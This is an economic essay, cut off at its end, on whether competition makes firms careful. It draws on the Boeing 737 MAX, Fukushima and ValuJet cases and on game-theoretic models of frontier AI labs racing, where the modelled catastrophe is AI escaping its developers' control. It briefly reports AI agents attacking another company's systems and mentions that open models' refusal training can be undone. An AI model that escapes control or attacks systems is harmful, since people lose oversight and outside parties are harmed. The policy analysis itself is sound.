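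Boeing had only one serious rival in large airliners, Europe's Airbus. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the aircraft's origins to that rivalry. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on the 737. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had launched the re-engined 737. One analyst estimated that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

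The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS to compensate. But it also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing

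391 × $1 million = $391 million

According to the minutes of a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff feared that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing about the change.

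Rivalry may have made the aircraft dangerous. Without the A320neo, Boeing might well have designed a new aircraft that didn't need MCAS. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2012 they cut 2,000 hours of work on testing the aircraft's electronics, and considered cutting another 11,000 hours of simulator work and flight-test support.

Others blame the lack of rivalry. An airline that distrusted Boeing could turn only to Airbus, and would have had to wait for new aircraft and retrain its pilots. In August 2017 Boeing told a supplier that a warning light, meant to show when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, didn't work on most of the fleet. It planned to wait until 2020 to fix the fault, and told airlines about it only after the first crash. A company that expected customers to leave would have had more reason to fix the fault quickly.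 Boeing also had plenty of money, so the financially weak airlines in Rose's study are a poor comparison. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks, which is more than eight times what it saved by not designing a new aircraft, according to the analyst's figures.

Neither reading fits all the evidence. American Airlines could take much of its business to Airbus, and its threat to switch led Boeing to develop the MAX. Southwest also had bargaining power, and used it to discourage extra training. On the other hand, Boeing had made similar mistakes when it didn't have to match the A320neo. Its 787 was a completely new design, but regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires, and investigators also found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight in that case.

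Airlines could compare fuel bills and training costs, but they couldn't inspect Boeing's software. A third manufacturer would probably have put more pressure on Boeing to hurry without giving airlines better information about safety. A monopolist would have had less reason to hurry, but it could have hidden faults just as easily.

The decision was also bad for Boeing. By January 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion. Avoiding the payment to Southwest was worth the risk only if it raised the chance of such a loss by less than about 2 percentage points. (Avoiding simulator training also helped Boeing sell to other airlines, so the true figure is higher.)

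But Boeing's managers may never have weighed the risk in this way. The chief project engineer, who approved the more powerful MCAS, told investigators that he hadn't known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He also hadn't known that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it and had considered the result "catastrophic". In the models of reputation and limited liability, a firm is one person who knows the risks. In a large company, the manager who makes a decision may not know what the engineers know, so the prospect of a huge loss may not deter a dangerous decision.

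### Inspectors on the company's payroll

The FAA has too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. At least four of these employees at Boeing knew that the test pilot had taken longer to respond than the four seconds that federal guidance assumes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure".

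In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more honest after plants stopped choosing and paying them. Boeing's authorised employees were checking the company they depended on for their salaries and careers, and that would have been true however many rivals Boeing had.

The committee blames regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The clearest evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The agency's penalties were also small. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle 13 FAA cases and investigations, about 0.015 percent of its gross profits over the period when most of the violations occurred.

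Other failures look more like ignorance than capture. The officials who approved the change to the manual didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful. After the first crash, a draft of an internal FAA review concluded that the certification had complied with the rules. Even an independent inspector might therefore have approved the aircraft, though probably not after seeing the test pilot's result.

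Market structure may still have made oversight harder, because the FAA had no second US manufacturer of large airliners to compare with Boeing. Foreign regulators partly made up for this. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9, another version of the MAX, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, counted eight minor injuries among the 177 people on board (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*). Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the plug during a repair, and nobody had put them back. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, Michigan Public (2025) reports, and investigators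 never learned who had closed the panel.

The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* reports that none of the specialists who were supposed to handle door plugs was at work when somebody closed this one. Nobody had documented the job, so there was no quality inspection to catch the mistake. The board also blamed ineffective FAA inspections and audits (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA (CBS News).

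The accident happened less than five years after the crash in Ethiopia, so 346 deaths and a $19 billion loss had not been enough to make Boeing's factory reliable. Having more or fewer rivals probably wouldn't have led Boeing to complete the missing paperwork. Requiring Boeing to account for every removed part before an aircraft left the factory would have been a more direct safeguard.

After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month. The limit reduced what Boeing could gain by hurrying, and didn't depend on what Airbus did. In 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 and renewed for three years Boeing's authority to do certification work on the agency's behalf. It also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors.

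### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors overheated and released radiation. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was a regional monopoly, so its household customers couldn't switch to another supplier.

*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) calls the disaster "manmade". TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cause a total loss of power. TEPCO took no protective measures, and the agency didn't order any. TEPCO also privately postponed a review of the plant's earthquake resistance from the official deadline of June 2009 to January 2016. When the earthquake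 struck, TEPCO had made none of the required reinforcements to the three reactors that later overheated.

TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it lobbied against them through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the industry's association. The regulator told plant operators that they didn't need to plan for a prolonged loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission thinks the regulator also lacked the expertise to stand up to the companies, and that this led to regulatory capture. The regulator didn't share its assessments of tsunami defences with the public, so the public couldn't correct its mistakes.

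TEPCO put off safety work even though it had no competitors, so such delays can happen without competitive pressure. This doesn't show that its monopoly caused the delay. Japan had several regional power companies, which lobbied together through a federation. Splitting TEPCO into smaller companies would have given the regulator more firms to compare, but the federation could have represented them just as well. US nuclear operators inspected one another's plants through a joint institute, and the National Diet of Japan's commission recommended that Japanese operators also monitor one another.

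Ramseyer (2012) offers a different explanation in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*. He argues that TEPCO took such risks because limited liability meant its owners would never pay the full cost of a meltdown. Suppose sea defences cost $1 billion and remove a 10 percent chance of a $200 billion disaster, while the owners have $8 billion to lose. Building the defences would reduce expected damage by $20 billion but the owners' expected losses by only $0.8 billion, so the owners would be better off financially not building them.

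| Who pays for the disaster | Expected loss avoided | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 10% × $200 billion = $20 billion | Yes |
| The company's owners | 10% × $8 billion = $0.8 billion | No |

The commission's evidence partly fits this account, since it found that TEPCO considered the risks to its own business and ignored those to public health. The two explanations could both be true, because limited liability could explain why the company wanted to delay and capture could explain why the regulator let it. A more independent regulator would address capture, but fixing the problem Ramseyer describes would require owners to have more at stake. Breaking up TEPCO would make that problem worse, because each smaller company would have less to lose.

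A third possibility is that TEPCO's managers failed its owners as well as the public. In a ten-year review, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) recalls earlier criticism of the company's weak governance and poor decision-making. If sea defences would have been worth the cost even to shareholders, Ramseyer's explanation isn't needed.

### ValuJet 592

ValuJet was a small newcomer in a competitive industry. It began flying in 1993 with two aircraft and had about fifty by the spring of 1996. It kept its costs and fares low partly by paying outside companies to do its heavy maintenance. On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of Flight 592, and the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

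The cargo included oxygen generators, which produce intense heat when they go off. A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had removed them from other ValuJet aircraft and packed them without the required safety caps. In its 1997 report, the NTSB blamed SabreTech for preparing the generators badly, ValuJet for failing to supervise SabreTech, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

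The FAA also had reason to act against ValuJet itself. Three months before the crash, FAA staff drafted a memo suggesting that the agency consider making the airline requalify for its operating certificate. The FAA let ValuJet keep flying until five weeks after the crash.

The ValuJet crash is the strongest of these cases for the view that easy entry is dangerous. An established airline with its own mechanics might have recognised the generators and kept them off the aircraft. But ValuJet's failure to supervise SabreTech is more likely to have come from rapid growth than from the usual cause, a shortage of money. The airline was making good profits, and it had more aircraft and contractors to oversee each month. The FAA could have limited that growth without closing the market to new airlines, most of which had no fatal accidents. A fire-suppression system might have saved the passengers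 on an established airline's aircraft as well as on ValuJet's.

### The firms nobody investigated

These investigations share a weakness as evidence about market structure, because they were all prompted by disasters. Suppose 90 of every 100 new aircraft programmes work under heavy schedule pressure, and the pressure has no effect on safety. If ten programmes end in disaster, investigators will on average find heavy pressure in nine of them. They could easily conclude that the pressure caused the disasters, unless they also looked at the programmes that ended well.

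Hindsight adds to the problem. Congressional staff received about 600,000 pages of records about the MAX. An engineer's question about relying on one sensor stood out because the staff knew how the aircraft had crashed. Before the crashes, it was one of many concerns engineers had raised, and some of the others may have been unfounded. Every large company probably has files containing warnings its managers dismissed.

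It is therefore useful to look at similar cases with better outcomes. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground. Tohoku Electric was also a regional monopoly, with the same regulator and the same limited liability as Fukushima Daiichi's owner. These conditions may have made a disaster more likely, but they didn't make one inevitable.

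In 1988, as in the ValuJet crash, hazardous cargo caught fire in the hold of a passenger jet. This one belonged to American Airlines and landed safely in Nashville. The fire shows that dangerous cargo could also get past the staff of a large, established airline, and with slightly worse luck it might have become the standard example of carelessness at a dominant one. The NTSB then urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds, but the FAA declined.

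Investigations can uncover a company's reasons for a decision, which accident counts can't. The minutes of Boeing's 2013 meeting record a commercial reason for playing down MCAS, so linking that decision to commercial motives doesn't require a statistical comparison. The minutes can't show how often other manufacturers do the same. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that it examined the FAA's delegation of certification only at Boeing. To learn whether Boeing's dominance made delegation more dangerous, investigators would have to examine delegation of the same powers at manufacturers whose aircraft haven't crashed.

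## Models of competing AI developers

Frontier AI is too new for long accident records or studies of past mergers, so economists have built mathematical models of how its developers might compete. A model's results follow from its assumptions, so they aren't evidence of what real companies do. But researchers can use the models to identify conditions that would make a race more or less dangerous, then check whether some of those conditions hold.

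### How a narrow lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early model that later researchers still build on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* measures enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team zero, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out.

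Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Overtaking gives the runner-up about *s* − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − *e*) × *s*, so it overtakes if

s > Δ/e

The leader therefore keeps its safety at Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If *e* falls to 0.5, because each team would gain something from a rival's success, the leader can maintain twice as much safety and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

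The number of teams matters because it affects how close the runner-up is likely to be. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). With *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is then 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

*Racing to the precipice* also reports that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that this holds only if a lead in capability largely decides who wins. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities is beneficial.

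### Why limiting resources can backfire

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

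The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI even after allowing for the danger. In larger markets, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

The effect of restricting resources such as computing power depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. In a crowded market it also makes AGI more dangerous, but with few firms it makes AGI safer, because they can put more into safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power in a market with few firms would therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Whether the delay is worth the added danger depends on what society could do with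 the extra time.

Competition can also make firms too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, so too few enter the market. They also find that premature deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

### When firms can respond to each other

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms make one decision and can't react to what rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time, from zero to a maximum of one. Meanwhile safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* below the maximum. Let *D* be how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, is

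λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

where φ starts at zero and never falls as *D* grows. Firms that develop no faster than safety therefore face no risk. Once one firm gets ahead of safety, both are in danger, even if it then pauses. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

At full speed, a firm's own development raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's development lowers them at a smaller rate β. In the simplest case φ is zero, so the hazard is λ₀ whenever a firm is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two comparisons. If both firms race instead of keeping to the speed of safety, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If a leader slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, the leader's profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)α.

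If α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and *g* is one half, the two cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent.

| Yearly hazard when a firm is ahead of safety | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to develop AI only as fast as safety allows, but neither can bring this about alone. Each will hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and race if it expects the other to race. The same two firms could therefore hold back or race without any change in market concentration.

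A hazard below the lower cutoff is not safe for the public. If two firms raced for 20 years at a hazard of 4 percent a year, the chance of disaster would be 55 percent. The firms would still race, because they count only their own lost profits. Even above the upper cutoff, a leader that starts far ahead of safety may keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only when it deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a lasting lead before its rival responds. With the figures above and a discount rate of 15 percent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms facing a 6 percent hazard will hold back only if the delay is shorter than about 2.1 years. At 5.5 percent, the limit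 is about one year. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain restraint however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track companies' internal progress could shorten the delay.

In this model, each firm has a reason not to speed up first, because its rivals can see it do so and respond. Information has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where knowing that a rival is close leads a team to cut safety.

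### Splitting a race into its causes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety, chooses what share to spend on making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

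| Case | Share spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The top row is an input rather than a finding. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose a share of 50 percent. The common rule is the one that maximizes the labs' joint profits, and it nearly stops capability research. Labs finish in 69 months under that rule only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which makes it about 2,900 times as large by then.

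Labs race for two reasons in this model. They compete for a commercial prize that early arrival makes them more likely to win, and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. For three labs this is 0.75 + 7.5 = about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule it is only *r*, or 0.25 percent.

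The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the result under a common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

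| Contest's share of the gap | If racing has a 75% chance of catastrophe | If racing has a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

So competition is the larger cause on average only if racing is very dangerous. If the chance of disaster from racing is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate is 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. The results also depend on safety knowledge building up over time. If it didn't, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

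One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If it adopts the capability share set by the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. Racing also offsets some of the benefit of extra safety work. When every lab raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs increase their capability share to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

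In this model, labs slow to the common pace without a rule if they all publish every capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so they no longer compete for a lead. Each lab's research also advances all the labs equally, so each has reason to consider all the danger it adds. The result no longer holds if labs publish late or keep some research private, and the model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings. The model also treats the danger as AI escaping its developers' control, so it doesn't count harm from people who misuse published research.

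### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes restraint easier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a real-options model, which treats deployment as an irreversible investment that a player can make now or later.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whichever of two players deploys it first, deployment costs 10, and there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster that costs each player 1,000. The expected payoffs are

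- deploying first: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = −460
- letting the rival deploy first: −0.5 × 1,000 = −500

Deploying is better by 40. If the harm from the disaster were 10,000, the payoffs would be −4,960 for deploying and −5,000 for not deploying, still a difference of 40. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the difference because each player suffers it whoever deploys. In this example, a player deploys once AGI is worth more than 20, although it expects to gain only if AGI is worth more than 1,020. Tan calls the range between 20 and 1,020 the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

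The result depends on the belief that the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival would also wait, waiting would be worth zero and deploying would still be worth −460, so both players could rationally hold back. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence, where waiting keeps the peace. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that players can sustain cooperation before a race begins if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

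The size of the disaster matters again if each player thinks its own AI is safer, because a worse disaster then gives each player more reason to deploy first. If a player gives its own AI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 percent, and a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, deploying first seems to reduce the expected loss by 10% × 1,000 = 100.

Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure. To eliminate the suicide region in this example, the player that came second would have to receive about 49.5 percent of AGI's value. Tan's alternative is to make the player that deploys liable for twice the disaster's cost to one player, but limited liability would prevent a company from paying nearly that much.

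### Comparing and testing the assumptions

| Model | Firms | Safety effort | What firms can observe | Who bears a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | Each team chooses it | Rivals' capabilities, in one version | Every team |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number | Uses the same resources as speed | Nothing they can react to | Every firm, even one that stays out |
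| Fudenberg and Koh | Two | Advances at a fixed speed | Rival's progress, at once or after a delay | Both firms, through lost profits |
| Gan | Three, varied from one to five | 5% of computing power | Nothing they can react to | Every lab, through lost value |
| Tan | Two | Grows with time before deployment | Whether the rival has deployed | Both players equally |

In all five models, a disaster hurts every competitor. A smaller AI accident might mainly hurt the company responsible, through lost customers or lawsuits. A company could protect itself from such losses by being careful, as in the models of reputation and liability, and the size of the loss would no longer cancel out. The five models therefore apply to catastrophes and are of little use for understanding routine failures.

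| Model | Assumption that drives the answer | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The runner-up can win by cutting safety | Whether leaders shorten testing when a rival catches up |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed and safety compete for the same resources | Whether developers that gain computing power spend a larger share of it on safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms notice and answer a rival's change of speed | How soon one developer's slowdown or acceleration changes another's plans |
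| Gan | A head start improves the odds of winning a large prize | Whether customers stay with the company that reached a capability first |
| Tan | The rival will deploy if the player waits | Whether developers hold back finished models while their rivals do the same |

Customer behaviour may be the easiest of these to observe. In Gan's calibration, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. If customers readily switched to whichever model was best, a head start would be worth less. Halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent with three labs still competing, a slightly larger reduction than going from three labs to two.

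## Which findings carry over to frontier AI

In the race models, the danger depends heavily on how many developers compete and how close together they are. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three companies at the frontier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and perhaps a fourth, xAI (also called SpaceXAI). Three companies of equal size would give an HHI of 3,333 and four would give 2,500, both well above the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. But many customers don't need the best model, and the market is much less concentrated if it includes slightly older ones.

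The leading AI companies are close together. On 7 September 2026, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model tied for first with 53 points on an index of model performance, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model led with 58. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so a company's unreleased models may put it further ahead or behind.

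Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, alter and run them. Goldstein and Salib put these open-weight models about six months behind the frontier. For hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Users can cheaply undo the training that makes an open model refuse dangerous requests. A dangerous capability that leading developers guard carefully may therefore be available without safeguards a few months later.

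The gap also limits how long the leaders could slow down and still stay ahead. If they halved their pace and the open developers kept theirs, a six-month lead would disappear in a year. The lead would last longer if the open developers depend on copying the leaders.

Economists disagree about whether the frontier will have even fewer companies. If training a leading model costs $1 billion, three rivals would spend $3 billion in total, while one company serving everybody would spend only $1 billion. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) describes competition as fierce but finds large economies of scale (savings from producing more) and scope (savings from offering several products together), which may concentrate the market later.

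Goldstein and Salib reply that matching today's best model costs a small fraction as much six months later, so a company can't keep its customers for long just by outspending everyone. They also think user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers. Their argument explains why many companies can sell good models. But a lower cost of catching up doesn't make it cheaper to be first, so the frontier could stay with three or four companies while dozens sell models that are slightly behind.

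### Everyday failures and catastrophes

An AI assistant that invents facts or deletes files harms the customer who pays for it. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon or breaks into another company's computers, most of the victims are people other than the customer. Evidence from other industries suggests six conditions that affect whether a company's self-interest makes it careful, and these conditions differ greatly between the two kinds of failure.

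| Condition | Everyday failures | Catastrophic external harm |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can see safety | Largely, through use | No |
| An accident costs the firm its revenue | Yes, if customers switch | Probably, but a near miss may cost little |
| The firm can pay for the harm | Usually | No |
| A regulator sets a floor | Partly, through general consumer and product law | Mostly voluntary in the US |
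| Being first pays | Yes, but customers soon find the faults | Yes, and the faults may stay hidden |
| Failures are survivable and teach | Yes | Near misses do, a catastrophe may not |

Even developers struggle to tell how dangerous a model is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections because it hadn't yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Customers know much less and have no way to compare such risks.

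A nuclear reactor stops earning money as soon as it shuts down. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, which delays future products but doesn't stop sales of existing ones. Governments can impose more immediate losses. Just Security reports that in 2026 the US put export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days because of their hacking abilities.

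Goldstein and Salib mention valuations above $500 billion for the leading AI developers. A company worth $500 billion has good reason to prevent $1 billion of damage, but it would bear at most 5 percent of the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

Unlike a new drug, which needs FDA approval, a frontier model can be released in the US without any agency's approval. An executive order asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary. A House bill would require outside audits and fine developers $1 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In December 2026 the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' controls over AI. The guidance emphasizes monitoring and independent testing, but it is not a new law, as STL.News' *DOJ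 AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) notes.

Fast followers reduce the reward for being first, but they can also make delay more expensive. If rivals will match a new model in six months regardless of when its developer releases it, an extra month of testing uses up a sixth of the time in which the developer can charge more for it. If the developer's main rivals have to copy the finished model, they can't start until its release, so testing costs the developer less.

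### Which results apply

| Finding | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Less profitable airlines had more accidents | Weakly | The link was unclear at the largest airlines, and frontier developers have ample investment |
| Everyday safety did not clearly worsen at reactors sold to owners who lost income from every shutdown | Only if a government can stop sales | An AI accident doesn't by itself interrupt the developer's income |
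| Competition between hospitals reduced deaths in some settings | For everyday failures only | Customers can compare reliability, but can't judge the risk to outsiders |
| Generic drugs with more competition had more recalls for dangerous faults | Yes, for precautions that buyers can't see | Safety work adds costs without attracting customers |
| Scientists who expected rivals did hastier work | Yes, more closely than the others | Being first pays and nobody has to approve the result beforehand |
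| Car inspectors and rating agencies with more competition were more lenient | Yes, for evaluators whom developers choose | The evaluator gains by pleasing its client |
| Banks with valuable charters took less risk | Partly | Developers have valuable futures, but could lose them by being slow as well as by being careless |

The result for generic drugs applies best to companies that host open-weight models. They all offer the same model, much as generic makers sell equivalent copies of a drug. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that competition between these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A host that spent more on detecting misuse would have higher costs than its rivals, and most customers would see no difference in the service. Frontier developers face less of this pressure because their models differ.

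The evidence on bank charters needs more adjustment, because a valuable charter encourages caution only if caution doesn't also put the charter at risk. That was true of a protected small-town bank but may not be true of a developer in a close race. Suppose skipping a month of tests raises a developer's chance of a ruinous accident by 1 percentage point, while doing the tests raises its chance of losing the race by 5 points. If either event would destroy the company's future profits, skipping the tests is the better choice for its owners, however large those profits are.

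The studies of scientists have a different limitation. Another team can redo a poor protein structure, and scientists might take more care if a mistake could kill people, including themselves.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out the protections they will apply as their models become more dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, judged their own risks partly by comparison with rivals' models.

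OpenAI, for example, said it might reduce its protections if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It promised to do so only if the overall risk didn't rise meaningfully, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the other developer. This policy has some logic, because one developer's protections achieve little if people can get a similarly dangerous model without them.

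Williams and colleagues object that a developer can't easily know what a rival's model can do or what hidden protections it has. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second poorly protected model adds to them. Small concessions can accumulate. If five developers in turn each accept 5 percent more risk than the one before, the last accepts 28 percent more than the starting level. An aviation regulator would be unlikely to let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

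The frameworks moved in different directions. In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed a sentence saying its adoption of protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, though it kept a narrower comparison for security. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

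Anthropic's revision is the most direct evidence that competitive pressure affects a developer's rules. It resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. The revision doesn't show that Anthropic has released a less safe model as a result. It also doesn't show that Anthropic cares less about safety, because a company might sincerely believe that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead.

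### Pauses and promises

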